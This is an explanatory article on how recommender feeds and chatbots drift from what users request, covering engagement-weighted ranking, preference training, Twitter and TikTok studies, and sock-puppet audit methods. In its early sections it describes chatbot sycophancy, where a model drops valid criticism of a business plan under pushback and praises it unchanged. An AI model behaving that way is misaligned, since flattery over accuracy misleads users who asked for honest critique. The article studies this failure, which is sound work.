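# How Recommender Systems and Chatbots Drift from What Users Ask For over a Session

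## Requests, sessions and the objectives that systems are trained on

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large pool, such as videos on TikTok, posts on Facebook or films on Netflix. A chatbot is a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, set up for conversation. People tell both kinds of system what they want, but after they have used the system for a while, what they get can be very different from what they first asked for.

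Suppose someone opens a video app in the evening and searches for beginner bread recipes. The results cover loaves, kneading and water temperature. The person watches two of the videos, then goes back to the main feed and scrolls. The feed shows a few more baking videos, then a cake shaped like a handbag, a man eating a whole loaf against the clock, and a series of arguments in restaurants, and after forty minutes the person still hasn't started making any dough.

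Someone else pastes a business plan for a coffee van into a chatbot and asks for a critical review. The first reply usefully points out that the sales forecast assumes a queue every morning, the budget has no money for repairs, and the owner does not yet have a licence for the pitch. The owner disputes every point for fifteen turns. By the end, the chatbot treats the missing repair fund as something to consider later rather than a serious gap, and it calls the plan well judged, although the plan has not changed.

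Neither person got what they asked for. Whether the software is to blame depends on things the two stories leave out.

### Request, session and drift

A *request* is what the user has explicitly said they want or do not want. Examples include searching, picking a topic from a menu, pressing "Not Interested" under a video and typing an instruction to a chatbot. Watching a video to the end is not a request, even though it may tell a platform a lot about the viewer. Deliberate feedback is usually called an explicit signal, and behavioural feedback an implicit signal. Feeds now take requests in ordinary language too. Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that in October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that accept a written description of a user's interests.

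A *session* is one continuous stretch of use, such as a run of recommended videos or the turns of one conversation. Studies that follow an account for days cover a series of sessions.

*Drift* is a change, over a session or a series of sessions, in how well what the system delivers matches the request. Suppose a user asks for baking videos. If three in ten videos are about baking at both the start and the end of the evening, the feed falls short of the request but has not drifted. A fall from eight in ten to one in ten would be drift, and a researcher could ask when it began and what the user did just before.

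Drift is always measured against the user's request, not the system's first answer. If the owner of the coffee van produces a signed licence at turn six, a chatbot acting as a critical reviewer should drop its objection about the licence. Dropping it is still what the owner asked for. Tests of chatbots make a similar distinction. One used in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges a model's answers and classes the changes that follow as "progressive" if the model moves to a correct answer, or "regressive" if it abandons a correct one, and only regressive changes are plainly errors.

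### How a recommender picks the next item

The system first gathers candidate items, which *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines as items plausibly of interest to a particular user in a particular context. For each candidate, it then estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as clicking, liking, commenting or continuing to watch. These are forms of *engagement*, meaning observable behaviour, which also includes watch time and return visits. A formula weights the estimates and adds them into one score, and the items with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The user's next actions become data for the following round. X's published documentation describes its main feed in a similar way, with one model predicting engagement for posts from accounts the user follows and from everywhere else.

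Companies have wider aims than clicks, including revenue and users who are content enough to come back, but these aims give no guidance on which of hundreds of videos to show at a given moment. Engagement is a more usable guide because every item produces feedback within seconds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason nearly every social media feed ranks mainly by engagement.

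An *objective* is the quantity that training or ranking tries to increase, and a company has several at once. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels. The lowest is the ranking formula. The second is the set of measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature, typically after a test of one or two weeks. The third is team goals, which the company checks over six to twelve months by comparing users who got the new features with users who did not. The highest is company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users. "Optimised for engagement" could refer to any of these levels. For example, a platform might rank by predicted clicks while its executives track only how many people return the next month.

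The bread search is one clue among many in this process. TikTok's user guide, *Control your scroll*, lists searched topics alongside likes, follows, viewing time, whether the user finished a video, and what people with shared interests enjoyed. The search term constrains the search results quite tightly, but once the person returns to the feed, that constraint is gone and the platform has almost complete control over what comes next.

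### How a language model learns from human judgements

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it on example conversations with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage is usually *preference training*, which uses human judgements of which answer is better. In the common version, people mark which of two or more answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers in line with those choices. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence and calls the scoring model a preference model. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference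 optimization) train the language model on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

In practice the score may combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists things the company's reward signals assess, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. They resemble the weights in the recommender's formula, but they are applied during training and affect every later conversation.

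The failure people most often associate with this kind of training is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's task. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) includes affirming a stance the user has only implied, when that conflicts with fact or sound judgement. The reference to the user's task matters in the coffee van example, since no fact settles whether a business plan is good. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that a user who asks for a critique should get constructive feedback from "a firm sounding board", not a sponge "that doles out praise". The model can still be polite, and it can change its assessment when the user makes a good argument.

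### Stated and revealed preferences

Both cases involve an old disagreement about how to know what a person wants. A *stated preference* is what people say they want, either when asked or by using a control. A *revealed preference* is what their behaviour is taken to show they want. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* illustrates the difference by comparing the kind of music a person says they like with the record of what they played.

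Economists have tended to trust what people choose over what they say they want. People say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops in town and then buy their books online. Another argument for relying on people's choices doesn't assume that they fool themselves. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that users often know too little about what is available to have settled preferences, and form them partly by using the system. Someone who searches for "beginner bread recipes" may never have heard of focaccia. If they linger over one focaccia video and the feed shows them another, it has given them something they wanted but hadn't searched for. A recommender that stuck rigidly to the search term would be worse for this person.

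Behaviour can mislead just as badly, though. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host who goes by behaviour refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. A platform sincerely trying to please its users could make the same mistake if it assumed they wanted everything they consumed. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe the guest's position in terms of meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A guilty pleasure is something a person enjoys but wishes they did not, and viewing time measures only the enjoyment.

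People may finish a video because they like it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true. Trattner observes that these reasons cannot be reliably distinguished by watch time alone. Moehring and colleagues rate a long comment or a purchase as a clearer sign of intent than scrolling or a quick like.

The human judgements used to train a reward model fall between stated preferences and behaviour such as clicks. A rater says which answer is better, which looks like a stated preference. But the rater is often not the business owner who asked about the plan, and picking the more pleasing of two replies takes only a moment, as a click does. An owner who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering paragraph is acting on an impulse that their original request was meant to guard against.

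A request does not settle what is good for the person making it. People ask for things they will not enjoy, and *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. The request is still a reasonable standard to measure a system against, because it is on record and the user chose it deliberately and can withdraw it. A feed that departs from a request may still serve the user well, but that claim needs evidence.

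### Three causes of a gap

The simplest explanation for the bread case is that the user changed their mind. They had a recipe after two videos and were glad to watch anything for the rest of the evening. A recommender that responded to this change worked as it should. Recommenders can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing to recommend a topic after the person has moved on. Trattner gives the example of a reader who follows news of an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the illness keeps appearing in the reader's feed.

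However, the system can help cause a user's change of mind. For example, a month of eating contests in a feed can give someone a taste for them. Ashton and Franklin argue that identifying the cause does not settle whether such a change is objectionable, since a recommender can also bring about changes that people welcome. Judging the change requires finding out what people think of their new taste.

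In other cases the system lost track of the request. A chatbot composes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, and by turn fifteen the instruction to be critical is one line near the start of a long text. The model may give that line too little weight. If the conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can process, the line may be cut off. A recommender can fail similarly when newer events push an old search out of the user's history, or when it classifies the handbag cake as beginner baking. These are failures of competence, which better memory or classification should reduce without changing the system's objective.

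The system may also have drifted because its objective rewarded something other than what the user asked for. In this case the request is available and the system could act on it, but another item scores higher. The eating contest has a longer predicted watch time than a second lesson on kneading. The reply that concedes the owner's point resembles the replies that raters preferred. Better prediction does not fix this and could make it worse, because a better predictor finds the high-scoring item more often.

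Preference training is not the only stage that can make a language model sycophantic. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, so if those answers are too agreeable, the model will learn to be too agreeable before raters have compared any responses. Researchers still disagree about where sycophancy enters, but they can investigate the question stage by stage.

### Telling the causes apart

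Researchers can rule out a change of mind by simulating the user. They run an account that follows a fixed rule, such as watching every baking video to the end and skipping the rest. For chatbots, they script the user's objections in advance and send the same fifteen messages to each one. If the output still moves away from the request, a change in the user's wishes cannot explain it. These simulations are less realistic, because no real viewer is so consistent. With real people, researchers can instead ask, during the session or soon after it, whether the original request still stands.

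To test whether a chatbot has lost track of its instructions, researchers can compare two conversations of equal length, one with fifteen turns of pushback and the other with fifteen turns of harmless talk about milk suppliers. If the chatbot's criticism softens equally in both, length is the more likely cause. If it softens only under pushback, the model is probably yielding to the user. Researchers can also ask the model to restate its instructions at the end. A chatbot that correctly reports that the owner wanted a critical review, and then praises the plan, has not simply lost the instruction, although the instruction may still have had little influence on its earlier replies. Repeating the request is a less conclusive test than it seems, because a renewed search for bread recipes both reminds the recommender of the request and gives it a new signal to score.

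A consistent drift in the direction the training objective favours suggests that the objective contributes to it. Forgetting alone gives no particular reason for feeds to move towards whatever holds attention, or for chatbot reviewers to become kinder rather than harsher. The pattern doesn't prove that the objective is the sole cause, because forgetting and training can work together. When a request loses its influence, the system falls back on the behaviour that training made most likely.

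The most direct evidence comes from changing the objective and keeping the rest the same. For feeds, this means ranking the same pool of posts twice, once by predicted engagement and once by what users say they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* explores this comparison. For language models, it means training copies of one model on different reward signals, or testing the versions that developers save after each stage of training. Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of three models whose developers had released them. Outsiders can't run either kind of test on most commercial systems. A researcher can use scripted accounts to show that a feed drifted without any change in the user, but may still be unable to tell whether the recommender stopped keeping track of the request or gave other signals more weight.

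## How ranking for engagement departs from what users say they want

A feed can put something other than what a user searched for at the top, even when it has the search on record and predicts the user's behaviour accurately. The calculation in a single ranking step is enough to cause this.

### One ranking step, worked through

Take the person who searched for beginner bread recipes and then went back to the main feed. The app gathers a few hundred candidate videos. Two of them matter here: a lesson on shaping a loaf, which the person asked for, and an argument in a restaurant, which they did not. For each video the system predicts how likely this person is to like it, how likely they are to comment, and how many seconds they will watch. An invented formula, simpler than any real one but of the same kind, turns the predictions into a score:

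score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 0.1 × expected seconds

| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping a loaf (requested) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 2.00 = 2.15 |
| Restaurant argument (unrequested) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 35 | 0.08 + 0.20 + 3.50 = 3.78 |

The argument video ranks first, even though the person is more likely to press "like" on the bread lesson they asked for. The other two predictions, viewing time and comments, both favour the argument. Viewing time supplies most of the argument's score, but if it were dropped from the formula, the bread lesson would still lose by 0.15 to 0.28 because arguments attract comments.

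The formula has no term for the user's request. The search can still affect the ranking indirectly, because people who search for bread tend to watch bread videos for longer, and a good model will already have raised the predictions in the table to reflect this. To make the search decide the ranking, the company could add a bonus for videos that match a recent search, but the bonus would have to exceed 1.63 points, equivalent to sixteen extra seconds of viewing.

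Now suppose the person watches the argument for fifty seconds, fifteen more than the system predicted. The system updates its predictions when the company next retrains the model, or immediately if the model's input includes the person's recent history. Say it now predicts forty seconds for the next video of the same kind. That video scores 4.28, so the lead over the loaf grows from 1.63 to 2.13. The loaf's score stays at 2.15 because the person never saw it and so generated no new data about it.

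The loop can also lower scores. If the person swipes the argument away after three seconds, the prediction for the next one might drop to eighteen seconds and its score to 2.08, which would put the bread lesson first. The system therefore corrects bad guesses about what will hold someone's attention, but it gets no such correction when a person watches to the end and wishes they hadn't.

### The weights in use on X and elsewhere

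X is the only large platform whose current ranking weights outsiders can read. It first released its new ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code's central model, adapted from the language model Grok-1, replaced rules that engineers had written by hand. The working weights followed on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), in an article titled *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like").

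The weights have since changed. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick goes through the release of early December 2026 and finds a weight of 0.708 for a like and 20 for sharing a post or copying its link, about 28 times as much. A reply between two people who follow each other also carries 20. The largest weight he lists, positive or negative, is −55.72 for "not interested", compared with −43.2 in August. Each weight multiplies a prediction, so a post loses points when the model predicts that this user will reject it, even if nobody has pressed the button.

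One predicted "not interested" therefore cancels 78.7 predicted likes. With a penalty of that size in the invented formula, the restaurant argument falls behind the bread lesson once its predicted chance of being rejected is about two percentage points higher. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed a similarly heavy penalty in the 2023 formula, arguing that users could improve their feeds by spending some time teaching the system what they don't want. The safeguard is weaker in practice because people rarely press such buttons. The model therefore has few examples to learn from, and many people who would rather see something else never say so.

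X also labels posts that seem designed to attract replies, and according to its description, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count. Mick thinks this rule is probably live but can't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Elon Musk promised that outside reviewers would be able to check the running system against the published version. Viewing time contributed most to the restaurant argument's top ranking, and in October Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading better, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

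Netflix asks new members what they like, then lets recent viewing gradually outweigh those answers, according to company help pages cited in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026). By design, revealed preferences eventually count for more than stated ones. This may suit members whose tastes have changed, but it treats members who have merely slipped into watching something else the same way. Spotify has said that clicks, streams and session length may be poor substitutes for long-term satisfaction, and its researchers have tried using early signals to estimate whether a listener will stay with a new podcast over two months.

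Companies still have a decent reason to rank mainly by engagement. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform, and return at higher rates in the long run, than people with chronological feeds. People who keep returning for months are usually getting something of value. The essay also finds that the items with the highest predicted engagement are often clickbait, scams or misinformation, which is why platforms add separate measures of quality to the ranking.

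### When a longer session is a worse one

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how a feed can bring people back and still leave them regretting the time they spent. It divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a forward-looking self, which knows how much the person wants to watch and what else they could be doing. The model treats the forward-looking self's wishes as what the person really wants. Requests usually come from that self. For example, someone typing "beginner bread recipes" has a plan for the evening.

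Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities describe what happens.

- *v* is the value of an item to the forward-looking self, for as long as that self is interested.
- *W* is what the person gives up by watching one more item, such as the time to make dough.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, in which case the person goes on to the next one without making a decision.

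The session then has two parts. While the person wants to be there, they watch 1/(1 − q) items on average and gain v − W from each. Once they have had enough, they still can't leave until an item fails to grip them. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

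A person who can see that the benefit will be negative does not open the app at all, and the session length is zero.

Moreishness makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. Take W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so that the person wants ten items:

| Moreishness *p* | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

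A company that saw only the middle column would think its product kept improving until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. Longer sessions can also come from better content. If moreishness is zero and the span rises until the person really wants fourteen items, the session is again fourteen items long, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. A company cannot tell from session length alone whether it has increased moreishness or improved the content.

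The platform in the model is trying to give users what they want, but it misjudges what that is because it has only their behaviour to work from. An outsider who wrote a browser extension to re-rank the feed using the same behaviour would make the same mistake.

In the model, a mismatch can also arise without an impulsive self, when content holds people for longer but each item is worth less to them. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. This is hard to detect by checking a feed against a request, because eight lessons on kneading all match a request for bread videos, even if watching them wastes an evening.

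Engagement can still be a good guide on some platforms. If no content on a platform is very moreish and all of it is worth roughly the same to users, ranking for session length comes close to ranking for benefit, and the paper proves a bound on the difference. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so that a little more of it helps users before it starts to hurt them. A company could find out how engagement relates to benefit on its platform by surveying users after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably good and also hard to stop consuming.

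The model doesn't fully explain drift because it holds the mix of content fixed for the whole session, and the system learns nothing while the person watches. It explains why someone stays after getting what they came for and why the company misreads this, but not how an evening that starts with videos about bread ends with restaurant arguments. Explaining that change requires including the feedback from the ranking step.

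### Accurate predictions, bored listeners

Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a model around this feedback and published it in 2026 in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight starts from the observation that people learn to like things. Listeners' enjoyment of a musical style rises with the first hearings, peaks, and falls once they have heard too much of it. Engagement with a song therefore reflects both its quality and the listener's familiarity with the style. A skip could mean that the song is bad or that the listener needs a few more hearings.

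Knight considers two kinds of curator, either of which could be software or a person. One treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality and doesn't account for how its own past choices have affected engagement. When a listener ignores an unfamiliar genre, this curator lowers its rating of the genre and stops playing it. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports Knight's proof that such a curator's rate of trying new things eventually falls to zero. The curator can also get stuck alternating between a good item it has overplayed and a mediocre one, without ever discovering that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again. Its predictions are still correct as long as it keeps recommending the same things, a situation economists call a self-confirming equilibrium.

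The other curator understands perfectly how familiarity affects taste but plans only for the near future. Platform tests run for weeks or months, while tastes take years to form, so the tests end before listeners' tastes have changed. Knight imagines a recommender in 1978 trying early hip-hop on listeners used to disco and funk. The recommender would have correctly predicted that they would skip it, but hip-hop took two decades to become the best-selling music in America.

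Surprisingly, moderate prediction errors raised long-run enjoyment across a thousand simulated runs, because overplayed favourites came up less often and unfamiliar styles more often. Large errors lowered enjoyment. Salvador points out that a company could add variety on purpose without making its predictions worse.

All of this is theory, untested on human listeners, and the best recent evidence from a real service points partly the other way. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which a better recommender moved viewing from the biggest hits towards titles of middling popularity, while total engagement rose. Better prediction evidently does not have to narrow what an audience watches. But the experiment counted plays across the catalogue, whereas Knight's claim is about one person's enjoyment over many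 years. Somebody could move from a famous thriller to a less famous one and be just as tired of thrillers. Both results can be true, and nobody has run the long experiment that would test Knight's prediction directly.

The self-confirming part of Knight's model also applies to the bread search, even though no one in the model asks for anything and its timescale is far longer than a session. After an evening of restaurant arguments, the feed has plenty of recent evidence that this person watches restaurant arguments and hardly any about their interest in bread. It may predict their next reaction very well, but that accuracy isn't evidence that it is giving them what they searched for.

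### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

The models show that a gap can open, but not how wide it is on a real platform. The most direct measurement comes from Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay hid them until the survey. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a reverse-chronological feed would show them. The two sets were shuffled into a single list, and participants judged what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

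People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might simply mean that they follow angry people. The chronological baseline already includes the effect of that choice, so anything the engagement ranking adds has some other source.

The table gives the differences between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed in standard deviations (SD). One SD is the typical spread of answers for the chronological feed.

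| What participants judged | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking showed people much angrier tweets, which they wanted about as much as the tweets they would have seen without ranking. For political tweets, people preferred the unranked ones. The engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each, and reading them left people feeling worse about that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made users spend more time on the platform, so by the measure the company could see, users preferred it.

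The researchers preregistered a prediction that the engagement ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company that tests for return visits should end up with a feed people enjoy. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The ranking seems to have picked tweets that provoked stronger feelings of every kind.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored the twenty or so tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, but the feed also favoured the reader's own side. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side,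 while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

This tilt may partly reflect the small pool of about twenty tweets, half of them selected by engagement. Users couldn't vote for a civil tweet from the other side if the pool didn't contain one. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. But the simulation overstates how well ranking by stated preferences would work, because it used people's actual answers. A working feed would have to predict those answers for millions of posts that nobody has rated.

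The study has limits as evidence about drift. It captured each feed at a single moment, so it measures a gap rather than a change over a session. Changes are easier to follow with sock-puppet accounts that researchers run for hours or days. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them. X has since replaced the ranking system, so the 2023 numbers do not describe the feed people see today.

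### What young adults did, and what they wanted

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied the same gap on a smaller scale, with twenty Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react naturally. Each then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but their reactions in the mock feed showed no such preference.

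That contrast is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers screened out four people who showed no gap because they wanted to interview people who had one, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The two tasks also encouraged different frames of mind, which made a split between Kleinberg's two selves more likely. The instructions for the scrolling task told people to act instinctively, while the coin task gave them time to think.

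In the interviews that followed, participants picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a young conservative) and built a news feed for that person from fifteen posts, which they could reorder or discard. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The hand-built feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top, and most participants found them more satisfying.

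These feeds, unlike Milli's simulation, did not favour one political side. They mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking, whose mixture came from a deliberately balanced set of posts. Several participants made a point of including both sides, and one placed Fox News next to CNN. The most likely reason for the difference is that Twitter users said which tweets they themselves wanted to see, whereas these participants were deciding what would be good for somebody else. People may well choose a more balanced feed for others than for themselves. Both kinds of answer count as "stated preference", so a company that ranked by it would have to decide which to collect.

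The comparison feed was also much cruder than a real one because it was not personalized, and the posts in the tasks did not come from participants' own feeds. One participant did report that liking a single conspiracy post on a real feed had brought many similar ones.

Four of the twenty built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task as a social media company would and tried to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed, but they didn't know which news outlets were reliable and chose eye-catching posts.

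## How sock-puppet audits work and how they measure drift in a feed

Researchers who want to know whether a feed drifts from a request over an evening or a fortnight have to record everything it shows and know exactly what the user did in between. They usually use *sock-puppet accounts*, which follow a fixed script, so a change in the feed can't be explained by a user changing their mind.

### An audit from start to finish

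*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 new accounts, run through American internet connections, mostly in September 2025. Each account had an assigned interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and nearly all also had an assigned side.

The first phase of an audit is *seeding*, in which the account shows interest in its topic. Here the software searched TikTok for a phrase on the topic and asked a language model which of the first 51 results fitted the account's topic and side. The account watched those videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and kept searching until it had watched 25. The researchers then waited a day so that TikTok's system could factor in the new interest.

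Next, the account browsed its main feed for about an hour a day, usually for 15 days. It watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its topic and side, and skipped nearly everything else after one or two seconds. Most accounts also treated cooking videos as a match, to provide a neutral topic for comparison.

The accounts waited briefly before skipping a video because an instant skip would look automated and a long wait would suggest interest. The software therefore has to decide quickly. KInIT, the institute behind the audit, explains in its technical report *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) that if a model spends more than a few seconds judging a ten-second video, the recommender treats the delay as a sign that the user likes it.

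The software logged more than 80,000 different videos. The language model assigned each one a topic and a side based on its title, description, author's name and audio transcript. These labels determined what the account watched, and the researchers later used them to measure how the feed had changed.

### An account that likes what it sees

In a hypothetical audit, a sock puppet searches for bread recipes and then likes every baking video in its feed. The first fifty videos include one about bread and one about cake. The app has far more cake videos than bread videos, so the next fifty include two about bread and six about cake. After a week the feed is mostly cake. The log shows a drift from bread to cake, but the account helped to cause it by liking every cake video.

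In the TikTok audit, accounts that had searched only for vaccination or climate videos still liked any cooking video that came up, and cooking gradually took over their feeds. Pecher and colleagues partly attribute this to the system responding to that occasional interest. If the accounts had been set to skip cooking videos, the results could have been quite different.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used this effect deliberately. Its program learned by trial and error when to like or skip TikTok videos, earning a higher reward the closer the next video came to a chosen topic and mood. It got TikTok to show twice as much negative mental health content as a controlled comparison did. This is good evidence that a user's actions can steer a feed toward such content, but it doesn't show how often this happens to ordinary viewers, because few of them are trying to get that result.

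An account that engages with every video on its topic and skips the rest pushes the feed towards that topic about as hard as a user can, so much of any shift towards the topic is due to the account itself. If the feed moves away from the topic, the account's behaviour can't be the cause, and either the system caused the shift or the platform has run short of suitable videos.

### What to compare the feed with

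A feed may show more bread videos only because a bread recipe has gone viral. To rule this out, auditors run a *baseline account* at the same time, which leaves out the behaviour they are testing. For example, two accounts might watch every video to the end, while only one of them likes the bread videos. Both are exposed to the same trends, so a difference between their feeds should come from the likes.

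However, two accounts that behave identically get different feeds. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, measured this by comparing hashtags. For each pair of videos, they divided the number of hashtags that appeared on both by the number that appeared on at least one. Pairs from the same account's feed had an average similarity of about 20%, while pairs taken across the feeds of two identically behaving accounts averaged 10%. An auditor can therefore learn little from a difference between a test account's feed and its baseline unless it is larger than the difference between two identical accounts' feeds.

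Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, ran at least eight identical accounts for each setting they tested, partly because platforms try out new features on random groups of users. They also kept paired accounts within seconds of each other, since YouTube's stock of videos changes constantly.

They trained accounts on 32 fringe or mainstream videos, then had each account open one new video and follow the recommendations from there. Their main finding was that the new video affected the recommendations much more than the 32 before it, so an auditor's choice of starting video determines a good part of the result.

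An account's history can affect later experiments, so *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a YouTube audit run from Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once. It also recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar separately, which lets an auditor check how much a search affects recommendations elsewhere on the site.

Accounts with other interests can also serve as a baseline. In an audit of advertising to minors, KInIT calculated what share of an account's adverts matched its interest, then subtracted the share that the same kind of advert made up for accounts of the same age with different interests. By this method, if baking makes up 12% of a bread account's feed and 10% of everyone else's, the account has barely influenced its feed.

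### Turning the log into a measure

The simplest measure is the share of items on the requested topic at each position in the session, across many accounts. Accounts get through different numbers of videos in an hour, so Pecher and colleagues grouped videos into half-hour blocks instead of by position.

Audits can also score relevance on a scale. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) started from 4,000 short videos on geopolitical topics and followed 50 recommendations from each. GPT-4o scored each video's title 0 for irrelevant, 1 for somewhat relevant or 2 for highly relevant. Plotting the average score at each position gives a relevance curve, and the area under the curve measures total relevance across the sequence. With 50 positions and a top score of 2, the maximum area is about 100.

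For videos about Russia's role in the world, the area was 8.10 when the simulated viewer skipped every video after three seconds, and 15.92 when it watched videos with relevant titles for longer. The area nearly doubled, but 15.92 over 50 positions is an average score of only 0.32. At least two thirds of the videos must have scored zero, even when the viewer signalled interest.

The area also doesn't show when the relevant videos appeared. A feed with eight highly relevant videos followed by 42 irrelevant ones has an area of about 16, and so does a feed with 16 somewhat relevant videos spread evenly over the session. Only the first feed drifted, and we need the curve itself to tell them apart.

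For the balance between two kinds of content, Pecher and colleagues used a ratio that runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that all the videos are of the first kind, −1 means that they are all of the second, and 0 is an even split. With *A* videos of one kind and *B* of the other, a formula that behaves this way is:

ratio = (A − B)/(A + B)

If 30 of a hundred videos are about bread and 10 are about cake, the ratio is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. If three of a later hundred are about bread and one is about cake, the ratio is still 0.5, although bread has almost disappeared. The ratio leaves out videos about other subjects, so it needs to be read with the share of all videos that are about bread or cake.

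That share can also mislead, depending on which videos are counted. One of the TikTok measures counted both cooking videos and videos on an account's assigned topic as videos of interest. The share could therefore rise even as the assigned topic disappeared, if cooking videos increased by more than the assigned topic fell.

A feed can also change tone while staying on the same subject, for example from sober war reporting to jokes about the war. A measure of topic alone would miss this shift, so *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) tracked emotion as well as relevance and topic.

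### When the classifier gets it wrong

All of these measures depend on labels, and 80,000 videos are too many to label by hand, so the audit uses a classifier. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of the bread videos it sees (its recall). If the true share of bread videos is 40%, the audit reports 0.8 × 40% = 32%.

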